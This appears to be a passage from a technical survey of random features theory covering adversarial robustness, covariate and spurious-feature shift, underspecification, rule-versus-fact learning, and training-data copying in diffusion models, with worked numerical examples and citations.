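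In this setting the attacker can also change the correct answer. Moving x along β changes β·x, but the error is still measured against the old label, so even the true function has a high risk. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, allowed only consistent attacks, which leave the correct answer unchanged. The true function then has zero risk when there is no noise.

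They studied minimum-norm regression without label noise, where the interpolator is the projection of the true coefficient vector onto the span of the training inputs. If d = 8n, seven eighths of the interpolator's squared length lies in directions orthogonal to the true coefficient vector, and a consistent attacker can use all of them. For r = 0.4, their formula gives the interpolator an adversarial risk of 1.09, compared with 1.0 for always predicting zero. Its ordinary error is only 0.875. Some ridge penalty always lowers the adversarial risk in this setting, and the best penalty grows with d/n. Early stopping also improved accuracy under attack in an experiment with shallow networks trained to distinguish handwritten ones from threes.

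### A robust model need not fit its labels

These results need not conflict with the universal law of robustness, under which a smooth fit of noisy labels requires many parameters. An attack of fixed size r is a fraction r/√d of the input's size, so the law allows a fit whose output changes by about r·√(n/p) under attack. At p = 10n this change is about 0.3·r, so p does not need to reach dn.

The larger difference is that the law applies only to models that fit the labels more closely than the noise level. Hassani and Javanmard point out that a robust model may do better by giving up some accuracy on the training points, and that a small model that fits its labels poorly can be very smooth. Peng and Yang note that the adversarially trained model in this analysis does not interpolate, unlike the models in their own theorems.

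In an earlier example, a linear model had to output 0 for (1, 1) and 1 for (1, 1.1), and the only exact fit had weights (−10, 10), a vector of length 14.1. An attacker who can move each input by r = 0.1 can change this model's output by 1.41, so its worst-case squared error is 2 on both examples. A model that always outputs zero has errors of 0 and 1, an average of 0.5, so adversarial training would not produce the exact fit.

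According to Donhauser and colleagues, adversarial training prevents interpolation in regression and acts much like a ridge penalty. It does prevent interpolation of the attacked inputs, since no linear model can fit nonzero labels on them exactly. But when the attack radius r is small, the model can still fit the original inputs exactly. For a single training example of length ℓ and label 1, a linear model with weight w ≥ 0 along the input has worst-case error |1 − ℓw| + r·w. If r is less than ℓ, this error is smallest at w = 1/ℓ, which fits the original input exactly.

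### A ridge penalty that changes during training

Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, made the comparison with ridge regression exact by following training step by step. He studied linear models and classifiers trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example and here uses every example once. When d is large, the risk during training follows a set of differential equations. For least squares with a single Gaussian class of inputs, each step is on average a step of ridge regression, with a learning rate and a penalty that change as training goes on. Up to a factor between 0.8 and 1.25, the penalty is

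λ ≈ r · (root-mean-square error) / (length of the weights).

The penalty is therefore strong when the error is large compared with the weights, and it weakens as the fit improves. If training converges, it converges to a ridge solution, which keeps the true coefficients almost intact in directions where the inputs vary a lot and shrinks them strongly where they vary little.

He also found that no constant learning rate brings the weights steadily closer to the best adversarial solution, even without label noise. In ordinary noise-free least squares, the true function fits every example, so the updates are zero once the model reaches it. In adversarial training, even the best solution leaves an error on each example, so each new example moves the weights away from that solution, and the learning rate has to shrink.

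The formula for λ suggests why width can hurt. In Sabelli's setting every example is new, so the error in the formula is a test error. With a fixed training set it is a training error, which a wide model can make small while its test error stays large, so its penalty becomes too weak. This probably partly explains Hassani and Javanmard's curves, although their proof uses a different argument.

The results of Javanmard and colleagues for linear regression are consistent with this. When there were fewer examples than parameters, adversarial training with a moderate r also reduced the ordinary test error, as a ridge penalty would. With ten times more examples than parameters, there was little overfitting to prevent, so adversarial training soon increased the ordinary error. The ordinary test error still had a double-descent peak, which moved to larger p/n as r grew. The error was lowest at a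 value of p below n. However, p equals d in their models, so these curves do not show the effect of width alone.

### Classifiers behave differently

All the exact random features results above are for regression. Class labels are easier to fit than regression targets, and a large enough model can classify every training input correctly even under attack.

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi calculated when this is possible for linear classifiers and two Gaussian classes. Below a certain ratio n/d, some plane separates the classes and lies more than r from every training input. In that range, adversarial training against perturbations of length up to r has no effect on ordinary accuracy. Without attacks, training with the logistic loss leads to the plane farthest from its nearest training input. The attacker reduces this distance by r for every plane, so the same plane is still the best. The boundary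 does not move, so accuracy under attack does not improve either.

If the attacker may instead change every coordinate by a fixed amount, adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy in the same range. For these attacks with d = 8n, Donhauser and colleagues found that adding a ridge penalty or early stopping to adversarial training improved both ordinary and robust accuracy.

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, took on the case closest to Hassani and Javanmard's. They analysed robust training of classifiers in a model that is equivalent to random features in the proportional limit, and they counted errors in three ways:

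- all errors under attack;
- errors under attacks that do not change the correct answer;
- errors of this second kind on inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack.

Making a classifier wider can increase or decrease its robustness, depending on which errors we count and the range of widths. More parameters can improve overall robustness while making some subsets of inputs more vulnerable, and trends that hold over a moderate range of widths can reverse in extremely wide models.

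They also found that consistent attacks are hard to avoid. By their formula, if a linear classifier's weight vector has a correlation of 0.9 with the true one, an attacker with r = 1 can change the classifier's decision on about a third of Gaussian inputs without changing the correct answer. With a correlation of 0.5, the share is about 61%.

### Large image networks

In experiments on trained networks, robustness improves slowly with size. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained convolutional networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. They fitted curves to the results and predicted that robust accuracy rises slowly with model and data size and levels off near 90%. A larger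 run with 300 million images reached 74% robust accuracy, three percentage points above the previous record.

This is compatible with the random features result, because the two studies vary different things. Hassani and Javanmard hold n fixed while p grows. Bartoldson and colleagues found that, with good synthetic images, the most efficient way to use more computing power is to increase the model and the data at about the same rate. In most of their runs the network also saw each image only once, so it had little chance to overfit particular examples. Their networks also differed from the random features model in being classifiers and in learning their features.

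The attack causes the predicted ceiling of 90% by changing some images so much that their original labels no longer fit. When the researchers showed people the attacked images that fooled their best network, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because roughly one image in ten had been changed this much.

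## What happens when test data differ from training data?

Test data can also change without an attacker. When a hospital replaces its X-ray scanner, for example, the images look different, but the signs of pneumonia stay the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of the inputs changes but the rule that links an input to its label does not.

A related problem arises with spurious features, which are correlated with the label only in the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a network that diagnosed skin lesions partly from the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The ink predicts cancer well in the training photographs but is missing when a patient arrives without a diagnosis.

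### Harder and easier shifts

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, calculated the test error of random features models under covariate shift in the proportional limit. Their inputs are Gaussian, with different covariance matrices in training and testing. The label is a linear function of the input with random coefficients, plus noise of variance τ². Their test error excludes the label noise.

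Plain linear regression shows which shifts do damage. With more examples than dimensions and no ridge penalty, its test error is

τ² · d/(n − d − 1) · (average of tᵢ/sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the variance of the training inputs along the i-th eigenvector of their covariance matrix, and tᵢ is the variance of the test inputs in the same direction. If the training inputs hardly vary in some direction, the model estimates that coefficient poorly, and the mistake is expensive if the test inputs vary a lot there. Suppose half the directions have training variance 1.5 and the other half 0.5. Without a shift the average is 1. If the two halves trade variances at test time, it rises to (0.5/1.5 + 1.5/0.5)/2 ≈ 1.67. If the test variances are 1.9 and 0.1 instead, it falls to 0.73, so a shift can also help.

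Tripuraneni and colleagues formalized this by defining a shift as hard if tᵢ/sᵢ never increases as sᵢ increases and the total variance does not fall. An easy shift has the opposite properties. They proved that a hard shift that leaves the total variance unchanged increases the test error of a random features model of any width, provided that τ² is at most μ*²/μ1² (for inputs with an average variance of 1). This ratio, which also sets the strength of self-induced regularization, is 0.36 for the ReLU.

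Many shifts are neither hard nor easy. For example, the test inputs might vary more than the training inputs in the most and least variable directions and less in between. The order of the errors for such shifts can depend on the width and the activation, so the definition doesn't classify them.

### What extra width does

With p larger than n, no ridge penalty and equal total variance, the formula has a simple structure:

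test error = E∞ + c · n/(p − n).

E∞ (the error at infinite width) and c do not depend on p. The table gives the formula's values for the ReLU with n = 3d, τ² = 0.25 and the hard shift from above, which swaps the variances 1.5 and 0.5. A model that always outputs zero would have an error of 1.

| p/n | Error without a shift | Error after the shift | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.98 | 4.62 | 0.64 |
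| 2 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| very large | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

Widening the model reduces the error on both shifted and unshifted test data, and it reduces the difference between the two errors. Tripuraneni and colleagues proved this for every hard shift that keeps the total variance unchanged, and their simulations with d = 512 matched the theory. They describe wider models as more robust, which is true in terms of the difference. In this example, however, the shift increases the error by a larger factor in wider models, 1.58 at infinite width compared with 1.16 at p = 1.1n, because it has the largest proportional effect on the part of the error that remains in a very wide model.

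The formula also explains a pattern seen in benchmarks. Since p enters both errors only through n/(p − n), the shifted error is a linear function of the ordinary error as the width varies. The slope is 1.15 in the example, and in general it is at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones. Experiments on image classifiers had already found similar linear relationships. One group reported that each additional percentage point of accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set came with about 1.7 additional points on a newly collected version of it.

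Tripuraneni and colleagues compared their lines with published accuracies of many classifiers on ImageNet. The slope was above 1 for greyscale versions of the photographs and below 1 for photographs that human annotators agreed about. The match is qualitative, because the classifiers differ in architecture as well as size, and accuracy is not squared error. The theoretical line is exact only without a ridge penalty, and it does not exist when p is smaller than n.

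The best ridge penalty λ also depends on the shift, but engineers usually tune λ on data like the training data. Tuning it on shifted data would make the error on that data fall steadily with width. When λ is tuned on unshifted data and the shift is hard enough, the error curve still has a peak, although no longer at p = n. This problem disappears at infinite width, where the best λ is the same for every shift that keeps the total variance. This λ is negative when τ² is below μ*²/μ1², because self-induced regularization is already too strong. In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) found that a shift can make a negative penalty optimal in ridge regression even if the training inputs vary equally in all directions.

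Later work extends these results. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) gives exact formulas for random features models trained by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with tiny steps, before a covariate shift. *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) studies ReLU random features with p much larger than n, for inputs whose variances decay so that fitting noise does little harm. There, too, adding parameters can reduce the error under natural shifts, though it can make a model more vulnerable to deliberate attacks.

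### Equal test error, different behaviour

These formulas describe the average over random draws of V. Two models with different draws can have the same ordinary test error and still behave differently on shifted data. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. They distinguish this from the ink example, in which the best model for the training distribution uses the spurious feature. In an underspecified problem, a reliable model with equally low test error may exist, but the training procedure does not specifically select it.

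Two random features models with the same test error can respond very differently to a small shift in the test inputs. Suppose two minimum-norm interpolators, one with random weight matrix V₀ and the other with V, are trained on inputs from a sphere and a noiseless linear target. Their test errors are equal in the proportional limit. But adding the same small vector to every test input, chosen with knowledge of V₀, roughly triples the first model's error and hardly changes the second's. Simulations with d = 80 and the ReLU agree with the formulas.

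A likely explanation is that the slope of each trained model contains an error that depends on the random draw. Adding a constant vector along the error for V₀ to every input moves all of the first model's predictions in the same direction. In high dimension, the error for V is nearly perpendicular to the error for V₀. For the same reason, a natural shift is unlikely to align exactly with either error. The calculation proves that every such model has a direction in which it is vulnerable, but it does not show how often real data shift in that direction.

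Their other experiments give evidence that the problem occurs in practice. In one, they predicted the pressure inside the eye from genetic data. Neighbouring genetic variants are so strongly correlated that the choice of which one represents its group hardly affects ordinary test error, so they built 1,000 linear models with different representatives. The models had similar errors on British participants, who resembled the training population, but their errors varied much more on non-British participants. The rank correlation between the two sets of errors was only 0.135. They also found that deep networks for images, text and health records can differ on such tests when only the random seed used in training changes.

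### Estimating the error without labels

A hospital with a new scanner has many new images at first but few diagnoses, so it cannot measure its model's error on them directly. But it can train two models and measure how much their outputs differ on the new images, which needs no labels. When models' error on shifted data is plotted against their error on ordinary data, the points can fall on a straight line, and earlier experiments with neural networks had found that disagreement follows the same line. In *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) tested whether random features models behave this way, using the same Gaussian inputs and linear target as Tripuraneni and colleagues.

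They defined disagreement as the mean squared difference between the outputs of two models. The answer depends on what the two models have in common:

- If they share the training set but have different matrices V, the shifted disagreement is exactly proportional to the ordinary one, for p larger than n and no ridge penalty.
- If they share nothing, the relation is still an exact line, but it need not pass through zero.
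- If they share V and have different training sets, there is no line.

A ridge penalty makes the lines approximate, and they disappear when p is smaller than n. Where a line exists, it has the same slope as the error line, but its intercept can differ, which matters for estimating the error itself.

The formulas show why. Two models trained on the same data have a disagreement of 2c · n/(p − n), twice the part of the test error that comes from finite width. The rest of the error, E∞, is the same for both models, so comparing them cannot reveal it. In the example above with p = 2n, the disagreement is 0.78 on ordinary data and 0.89 after the shift, and the ratio gives the correct slope of 1.15. Multiplying the ordinary error of 0.49 by this slope gives an estimate of 0.57, while the true shifted error is 0.61. The estimate is too low by 0.045 at every width, which is more than a quarter of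 the shifted error at infinite width. A few labelled examples from the new distribution would be enough to estimate the missing constant.

The same formula implies a limit on the ambiguity that D'Amour and colleagues found. As p grows with n fixed, two models trained on the same data approach the same predictions, so the choice of V should stop mattering. Models with different training sets still disagree at infinite width.

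Lee and colleagues also trained ReLU random features models on 1,000 real images, with d = 3,072 and p from 3,000 to 49,000. The test data were corrupted photographs from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and tissue slides from a hospital that had not supplied training data. Disagreement followed a line on all three, but the error did not follow a clear line on Tiny ImageNet or the tissue slides. Lee and colleagues attribute this to concept shift, in which the rule linking images to labels also changes. Disagreement cannot detect such a change because it never uses the labels. The method therefore falls short in the medical setting, where an estimate without labels would be most useful.

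### Features that correlate with the label

In the covariate shifts above, the coefficients of the true function are random, so no direction is special. Spurious features are special, because their true coefficient is zero while training data make them look useful. Bombari and Mondelli studied this case in 2025. One half of each input is a core part, such as the boat in a photograph, and the other half is a spurious part, such as the water. The label depends only on the core part, but the two parts are correlated. (An earlier section covered irrelevant features that are independent of the core part, which a model can only memorize one example at a time.)

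To measure how much the model relies on the spurious part, they query it as in that earlier work, combining the water from a new picture of a boat with an independently drawn object, say a truck. C is the covariance between the model's output on this query and the label of the original picture. If the model ignores the water, C is zero. A larger C also guarantees a larger error on data in which objects and backgrounds occur independently.

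A coloured version of MNIST reduces the problem to two numbers. The core feature is 1 if the digit is a one and −1 if it is a zero. The spurious feature is 1 if the digit is red and −1 if it is blue, and in training it has correlation 0.8 with the digit. The label equals the core feature. Linear regression with unlimited data and penalty λ then gives the colour the weight

0.8·λ / ((1 + λ)² − 0.64),

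and C is 0.8 times this weight. (Here and below, the penalty is relative to the average loss per example.)

| λ | Weight on digit | Weight on colour | Output for a red one | Output for a blue one | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Without a penalty the model uses the digit alone. The penalty acts on squared weights, so it is smaller when the model splits the weight between two correlated features than when it gives one of them a large weight. At λ = 1 the output for a blue one has almost reached the boundary at zero. C reaches its maximum of 0.2 at λ = 0.6 and falls for much larger penalties, because all the outputs shrink.

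Bombari and Mondelli proved the general version for Gaussian data with a linear target and n proportional to d. With more examples than dimensions and no penalty, C is zero on average over the label noise. But when labels are noisy, some penalty usually lowers the ordinary test error. They also proved that, with enough examples per dimension and core features that vary equally in all directions, the λ with the lowest ordinary test error lies in the range where C is positive and still rising. Tuning λ on data like the training data therefore leads to a model that uses the spurious feature, which is reasonable while boats still appear on water but harmful if they no longer do.

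### Why simple features are tempting

Deep networks seem to prefer simple patterns, but "simple" is hard to define for a background of thousands of pixels. Bombari and Mondelli measure the simplicity of the spurious part by the largest eigenvalue of its covariance matrix. The pixels of a plain blue background change together, so nearly all its variance lies in a few directions. A ridge penalty hardly shrinks a model's dependence on directions with large variance. Bombari and Mondelli's upper bound on C rises with the largest eigenvalue. The bound falls when the spurious part varies more for a given core part, because the two parts are then less closely related.

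In the two-number example, this effect is strong enough to change a prediction. If the colour takes the values 2 and −2 instead of 1 and −1, with the same correlation and λ = 1, C rises from 0.19 to 0.34. The output for a blue one becomes −0.10, so the model now predicts the digit associated with blue, which is wrong.

A test on CIFAR-10 used models trained with λ = 1 on 10,000 images to tell boats from trucks. Before training, the image backgrounds were transformed to spread their variance more evenly over all directions. With more evenly spread backgrounds, C was smaller for both linear regression and random features, but the ordinary test error was larger. The largest eigenvalue was divided by the total variance, so the result reflects how concentrated the variance is and not simply how strong the background is.

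Work on trained networks suggests that a preference for simplicity can help or harm. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) adds a spurious pixel to MNIST images. When the pixel is faint, stochastic gradient descent does better than Muon, a newer training algorithm that learns features more evenly, but when it is bright, gradient descent concentrates on it and Muon does better. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) explains the preference as a trade-off between how briefly a model can be described and how well it predicts the data. In its theory and in a partly synthetic benchmark, networks move from simple shortcuts to more complex features as the training set grows. More data can therefore help by ruling out a shortcut, or harm by letting the network learn a complex but unreliable cue.

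### Width as a ridge penalty

Linear regression has no separate width, so Bombari and Mondelli turned to random features to study the effect of p. They proved that when p is much larger than n, and n is proportional to d, the random features model gives nearly the same output as linear regression on the raw inputs with the penalty

(μ*²/μ1²)·(d/n) + (d/(μ1²·p))·λ.

The first term is the self-induced regularization described earlier, and it remains when λ is zero. A wide random features model therefore relies on spurious features to some extent even without a ridge penalty, unlike linear regression with enough data.

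Gaussian equivalence was not enough to prove this, because C depends on the outputs for unusual combinations of features. The new theorem shows that the two models' outputs nearly match on individual new inputs, which may come from a different distribution than the training data. It requires an odd activation function, which excludes ReLU, and its error bound shrinks only like 1/d^(1/8), up to logarithmic factors. At the size of CIFAR-10 that bound is too weak to guarantee anything, so the evidence at ordinary sizes comes from experiments.

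In simulations with 800 input coordinates and n = 2,000, the tanh activation, which has a built-in penalty of about 0.05, gave a clearly positive C at λ = 0. A nearly linear activation with a built-in penalty of about 0.005 gave a C close to zero. A two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained also kept a substantial C with almost no penalty, on coloured MNIST digits and on images of boats and trucks.

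Reliance on spurious features should level off as width grows, because the first term does not contain p and the second shrinks as p grows. When p is far above n and λ is at or near zero, a model ten times wider should rely on the background about as much as before. How much it does so depends on the activation and the number of examples per input dimension.

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that increasing a model's width far beyond the point of zero training error could raise the error on minority groups, such as boats on land, while lowering the average error. They observed this in simulations and on two image data sets. In a linear setting, they explain it by a tendency to memorize as few examples as possible, where memorizing means fitting an example's label through details unique to that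 example. A model that relies on the background has to memorize only the minority examples, which are fewer than it would have to memorize if it relied on a noisier core feature.

The usual remedy, giving minority examples more weight in the loss, failed in these large models. Reweighting doesn't change a minimum-norm interpolator, because its training loss is zero however we weight the examples. Discarding part of the majority group worked better, even though it wastes data.

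These findings are consistent with the results of Tripuraneni and colleagues, which concern the error averaged over random linear targets. Such targets rarely give the background a coefficient of exactly zero. When a target does, a shift that breaks the correlation between background and label may increase the error far more than it would for a typical target.

### Data augmentation as a remedy

Engineers often augment the training data to keep a model from relying on irrelevant features, for example by adding recoloured digits. Morisset and colleagues calculated how this affects the test error of regression on fixed features, with p at most proportional to n. In the simplest case, the alterations leave the labels and the average features unchanged, and the model uses the right features. Augmentation then acts as an additional ridge penalty, whose strength in each direction is proportional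 to the variance that the alterations create there. An ordinary ridge penalty treats all directions alike, which is how it pushed weight onto the colour.

In the coloured-digits example, the penalty from augmentation helps when it falls on the colour and hurts when it falls on the digit. With λ = 1, adding independent noise of variance 4 to the colour of every training copy lowers the weight on the colour from 0.24 to 0.07 and raises the weight on the digit from 0.40 to 0.47. The output for a blue one rises from 0.17 to 0.40. If the noise is added to the digit instead, the weight on the colour rises to 0.35, the weight on the digit falls to 0.12, and the output for a blue one falls to −0.23.

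The remedy depends on knowing which features are irrelevant. An engineer who knows that colour doesn't matter can randomize it, but often nobody knows which accidental feature the model has picked up. The theorem does not identify which feature to randomize. It also assumes that test data come from the same distribution as the original training data, so the example's conclusion about shifted data is an inference from the form of the penalty rather than a direct result of the theorem.

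In their test on real data, Morisset and colleagues removed a square of 25 pixels from the centre of MNIST digits and predicted it from the other 759. Adding noise, randomly masking pixels, and mixing the two all reduced the error when training examples were scarce relative to p. The formulas require population covariances, which the researchers estimated from the full MNIST training set. They say that practitioners cannot yet use the results to predict whether a particular augmentation will help.

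## When does a model store its data instead of the pattern?

Engineers use ridge penalties, data augmentation and private training to keep a model from depending on the details of particular examples. But some details are worth keeping, such as the irregular verbs of a language. Farné and colleagues built the Rules-and-Facts model to calculate when one model can both learn a rule and store its exceptions.

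### Learning a rule and storing exceptions

The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors with d coordinates. For most of the n training examples, the label is the sign of u·x, where u is a fixed direction. The remaining examples, a share η of the total, are the "facts", and their labels are coin flips. The learner does not know which examples are facts, so to the learner they look exactly like label noise. The researchers do know, and they measure two errors:

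- The rule error is the share of new inputs on which the model's answer differs from the sign of u·x.
- The recall error is the share of the training facts to which the model gives the wrong label.

Guessing gives 50% on both.

Farné and colleagues used the replica method to derive both errors in the proportional limit. The rule error is arccos(c)/π, where c is the correlation between the model's output and u·x on new inputs. A correlation of 0.79 gives an error of 21%.

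The recall error follows from the leave-one-out formula for ridge regression. With squared loss, the output on a fact with label y is (f₋₁ + h·y)/(1 + h), where f₋₁ is again the output of the model trained without that fact and h shrinks as λ grows. The answer is wrong only if f₋₁ has the opposite sign to y and |f₋₁| > h. Because the label is random, the recall error equals the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds h/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the model's outputs on new inputs.

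The table shows the results of these formulas for infinitely wide random features models with n = 2.2d and η = 10%. The "best penalty" is the one with the lowest rule error. No method of any kind can get the rule error below 20.1% here.

| Model | Rule error, vanishing penalty | Recall error, vanishing penalty | Rule error, best penalty | Recall error, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression on x | 22.9% | 20% | 20.8% | 24% |
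| Random features, erf (an S-shaped function) | 22.1% | 0% | 20.8% | 17% |
| Random features, ReLU | 21.2% | 0% | 20.8% | 1% |
| Random features, ideal activation | 20.8% | 0% | 20.8% | 0% |

Linear regression cannot both learn the pattern set by u and store the facts. Its d weights are too few to store them, and even recovering u exactly would not help, because their labels are unrelated to u. In a wide random features model, the nonlinear part of the activation gives each training example a direction in feature space that it barely shares with the others. The model can store a label along that direction with little effect on its predictions for new inputs.

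The activation matters because it sets the model's built-in ridge penalty, an effect called self-induced regularization. The best straight-line fit to these labels accounts for a share 2(1 − η)²/π of their variance, which is 52% for η = 10%. The best ridge penalty for linear regression, d divided by the signal-to-noise ratio, is therefore 0.94·d. The ReLU (0.36·d) and erf (0.09·d) have smaller built-in penalties, so reaching the lowest rule error requires an explicit penalty, which makes the model recall the facts less well. The ideal activation has a built-in penalty of exactly 0.94·d and needs no explicit one. With a larger built-in penalty, the model would still recall every fact but would learn the rule less well. The ideal value does not depend on n, but it rises with the share of facts, to 1.45·d at η = 20%.

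As the model gets wider (larger p/d), it can reach lower rule error and lower recall error together, and its results quickly approach those of infinite width. With squared loss, perfect recall requires interpolation, so p must be at least n.

With the hinge loss, the activation that gives the lowest rule error no longer recalls every fact at its best penalty. The rule error can be slightly lower than with squared loss, but there is always some trade-off between learning the rule and recalling the facts.

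The gap between the random features model and the best possible method is larger when there is plenty of data. With squared loss, the model's rule error falls as √(d/n) for any activation and penalty, while the best method's falls as d/n. For η = 10% and n = 100d, the formulas give 3.1% for the random features model and 0.7% for the best method. In numerical results, the error with hinge loss falls at nearly the same slow rate as with squared loss. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any neural network can reach the d/n rate and still store the facts.

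They then repeated the task with CIFAR-10 photographs. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were pictures of cars with random labels, which made up 20% of the training set. For the Gaussian kernel, the width that gave the lowest rule error without a penalty differed from the width that did so with a tuned penalty, much as the theory predicts for the hinge loss.

Networks that learned their features did better than random features. The researchers trained convolutional networks on 6,144 of these pictures, froze everything except the last layer, and refitted that layer with many different penalties. When each model used the penalty that was best for cats and dogs, the random features model forgot a substantial fraction of the cars, while a trained four-layer network remembered every car's label. The experiment is easier than the theoretical task in one respect, because all its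 facts are cars, which a network can separate from the cats and dogs by their appearance. In the theory, the facts look like all the other inputs.

### Why a perfect fit copies the data

Storing labels can be useful, but a model that generates images should usually not return its training images. The standard image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. During training, the algorithm mixes each training image x with Gaussian noise z to get √(1 − s)·x + √s·z, where the noise level s lies between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict z from the mixture. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in many small steps until s reaches 0. The function that best fits a finite training set of n images estimates the clean image as a weighted average of those images. When s is small, nearly all the weight is on the training image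 closest to the noisy one, so every run with this function ends at a training image.

Suppose the training set is two one-pixel images with values 1 and −1, and the noisy value is 0.3. At a noise level of s = 0.1, a perfect fit to the training data gives 0.99 as the estimate of the clean value. The correct estimate would be 0.28 if the data came from a standard Gaussian distribution. At s = 0.9, the two estimates are 0.11 and 0.09. They therefore nearly agree when there is a lot of noise and disagree when there is little.

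Overfitting in diffusion models differs from overfitting in regression because no label is wrong. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that the correct function does not minimize the training loss. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) concludes that diffusion models can produce new images only because training does not minimize the loss perfectly. A model that fit perfectly would stop copying its training data only if n grew exponentially with d, which is infeasible for images. Whether a real model copies depends on how closely it approaches the perfect fit, which in turn depends on its width and training time.

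### Width and noise level

The effect of width is the subject of work by George, Veiga and Macris (2026), in *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features*. They replaced the network with a random features model whose output has d coordinates, one for each pixel. Each coordinate has its own p trained weights, so p is still the width but the total number of trained weights is d·p. The data are Gaussian, and a separate model handles each noise level. (The literature calls these score models, because predicting the noise is equivalent to estimating the score, the gradient of the logarithm of the noisy data's density.)

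Researchers calculated the training and test errors in the proportional limit, with a small ridge penalty, for two extreme cases. In one, the algorithm mixes each training image with unlimited draws of noise, and in the other it uses a single draw per image. Real training is closer to the unlimited case, because each image is mixed with fresh noise every time the network trains on it.

With unlimited noise draws and a low noise level, the model's behaviour changes at p = n. If p is much smaller than n, the model cannot get close to the perfect fit, and its test error is small. Near p = n the test error rises rapidly. For larger p the training error falls towards zero and the test error stays high, with no second descent, because the model now approximates the function that leads back to the training images. At p = n the model has d·n trained weights, the same as the number of values in the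 training set. This is also roughly the size at which attackers can rebuild the data from the weights.

Extra width does no harm at high noise levels, because the function that fits the training data perfectly is almost the same as the correct one. The harm occurs in the last steps of generation, when little noise remains and the model pulls the image towards the nearest training example.

With a single draw per image, the problem becomes ordinary regression with noisy labels, and double descent returns. At low noise levels, the test error is at least a hundred times smaller than with unlimited draws. More draws help when p is below n, because they average out the noise, but hurt when p is above n, because the model learns to point back to the training image from every direction around it.

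George and colleagues tested this by counting a generated sample as a copy if its distance to the nearest training example was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. With 50 noise draws per example, copying was common when n was below p and absent when n was above it. They started these runs close to a training example, so the test shows that the model stays near an example once there, but not how often a run from pure noise would get there. For a more realistic check, they trained U-Nets, the usual networks for diffusion models, on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and handwritten digits. Copying increased as n/p fell and, in the overparameterized networks, as the number of noise draws rose.

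### Two training times

Practical diffusion models have many more parameters than training images, yet they usually produce new images. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) offer training time as one explanation. They trained U-Nets with about 4 million parameters on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale face photographs from CelebA, each 32 × 32 pixels.

The quality of the generated faces stopped improving after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the number of training images, n. The model began copying its training images only after about 300·n steps. With 1,024 images, it therefore generates good new faces between roughly 100,000 and 300,000 steps. With 16,384 images, this window extends to about 5 million steps. With fewer than about 330 images, the rule implies that copying begins before the faces are good, so no stopping time gives good faces without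 copying.

Memorization time still grew in proportion to the number of training images, n, when every step used all of them, so the delay isn't only due to each image being shown less often in a larger dataset. The gap between training and test loss opened somewhat before the copying began, so an engineer who monitors the loss on held-out images can notice the problem in time.

The researchers varied the width so that the networks had 1, 4 or 16 million parameters. Wider networks started copying their training data after fewer steps, but they also learned to generate good images after fewer steps. Both times were inversely proportional to the width, so the ratio between them stayed the same.

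The random features model explains the two times. As in private training, the time to learn each component of the solution is inversely proportional to an eigenvalue, here of the p × p matrix of feature correlations. When p is much larger than n and n much larger than d, these eigenvalues form three groups:

| Number of eigenvalues | Typical size | What the model learns along them | Training time |
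|---|---|---|---|
| d | p/d | the common structure of the data | independent of n |
| n | p/n | the details of individual examples | proportional to n/d |
| the rest | of order 1 | nothing that affects the training or test loss | – |

The details of individual examples thus take about n/d times as long to learn as the common structure. This ratio is the same as in private training and does not depend on the width. In simulations with d = 100 and p = 6,400, the training and test losses separated at the predicted times. If training never stops, the model reaches the regime George and colleagues calculated, where it copies heavily when p is well above n.

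*First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) showed for NTK regression that the slow components come from noising each image repeatedly. With only one draw of noise per image, the slow components that lead to copying do not exist. With several draws, the noisy versions of an image form a cluster, and a new group of small eigenvalues appears along the differences between the noise draws in a cluster. Fitting these components makes the model insensitive to the noise around each training image, as the perfect fit is.

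The same behavior appears in the polynomial regime. With d = 1,000 and n = 30 million, the model learns the linear part of the target in a time of order 1, the quadratic part in a time of order 1,000, and the details of individual examples in a time of order 30,000.

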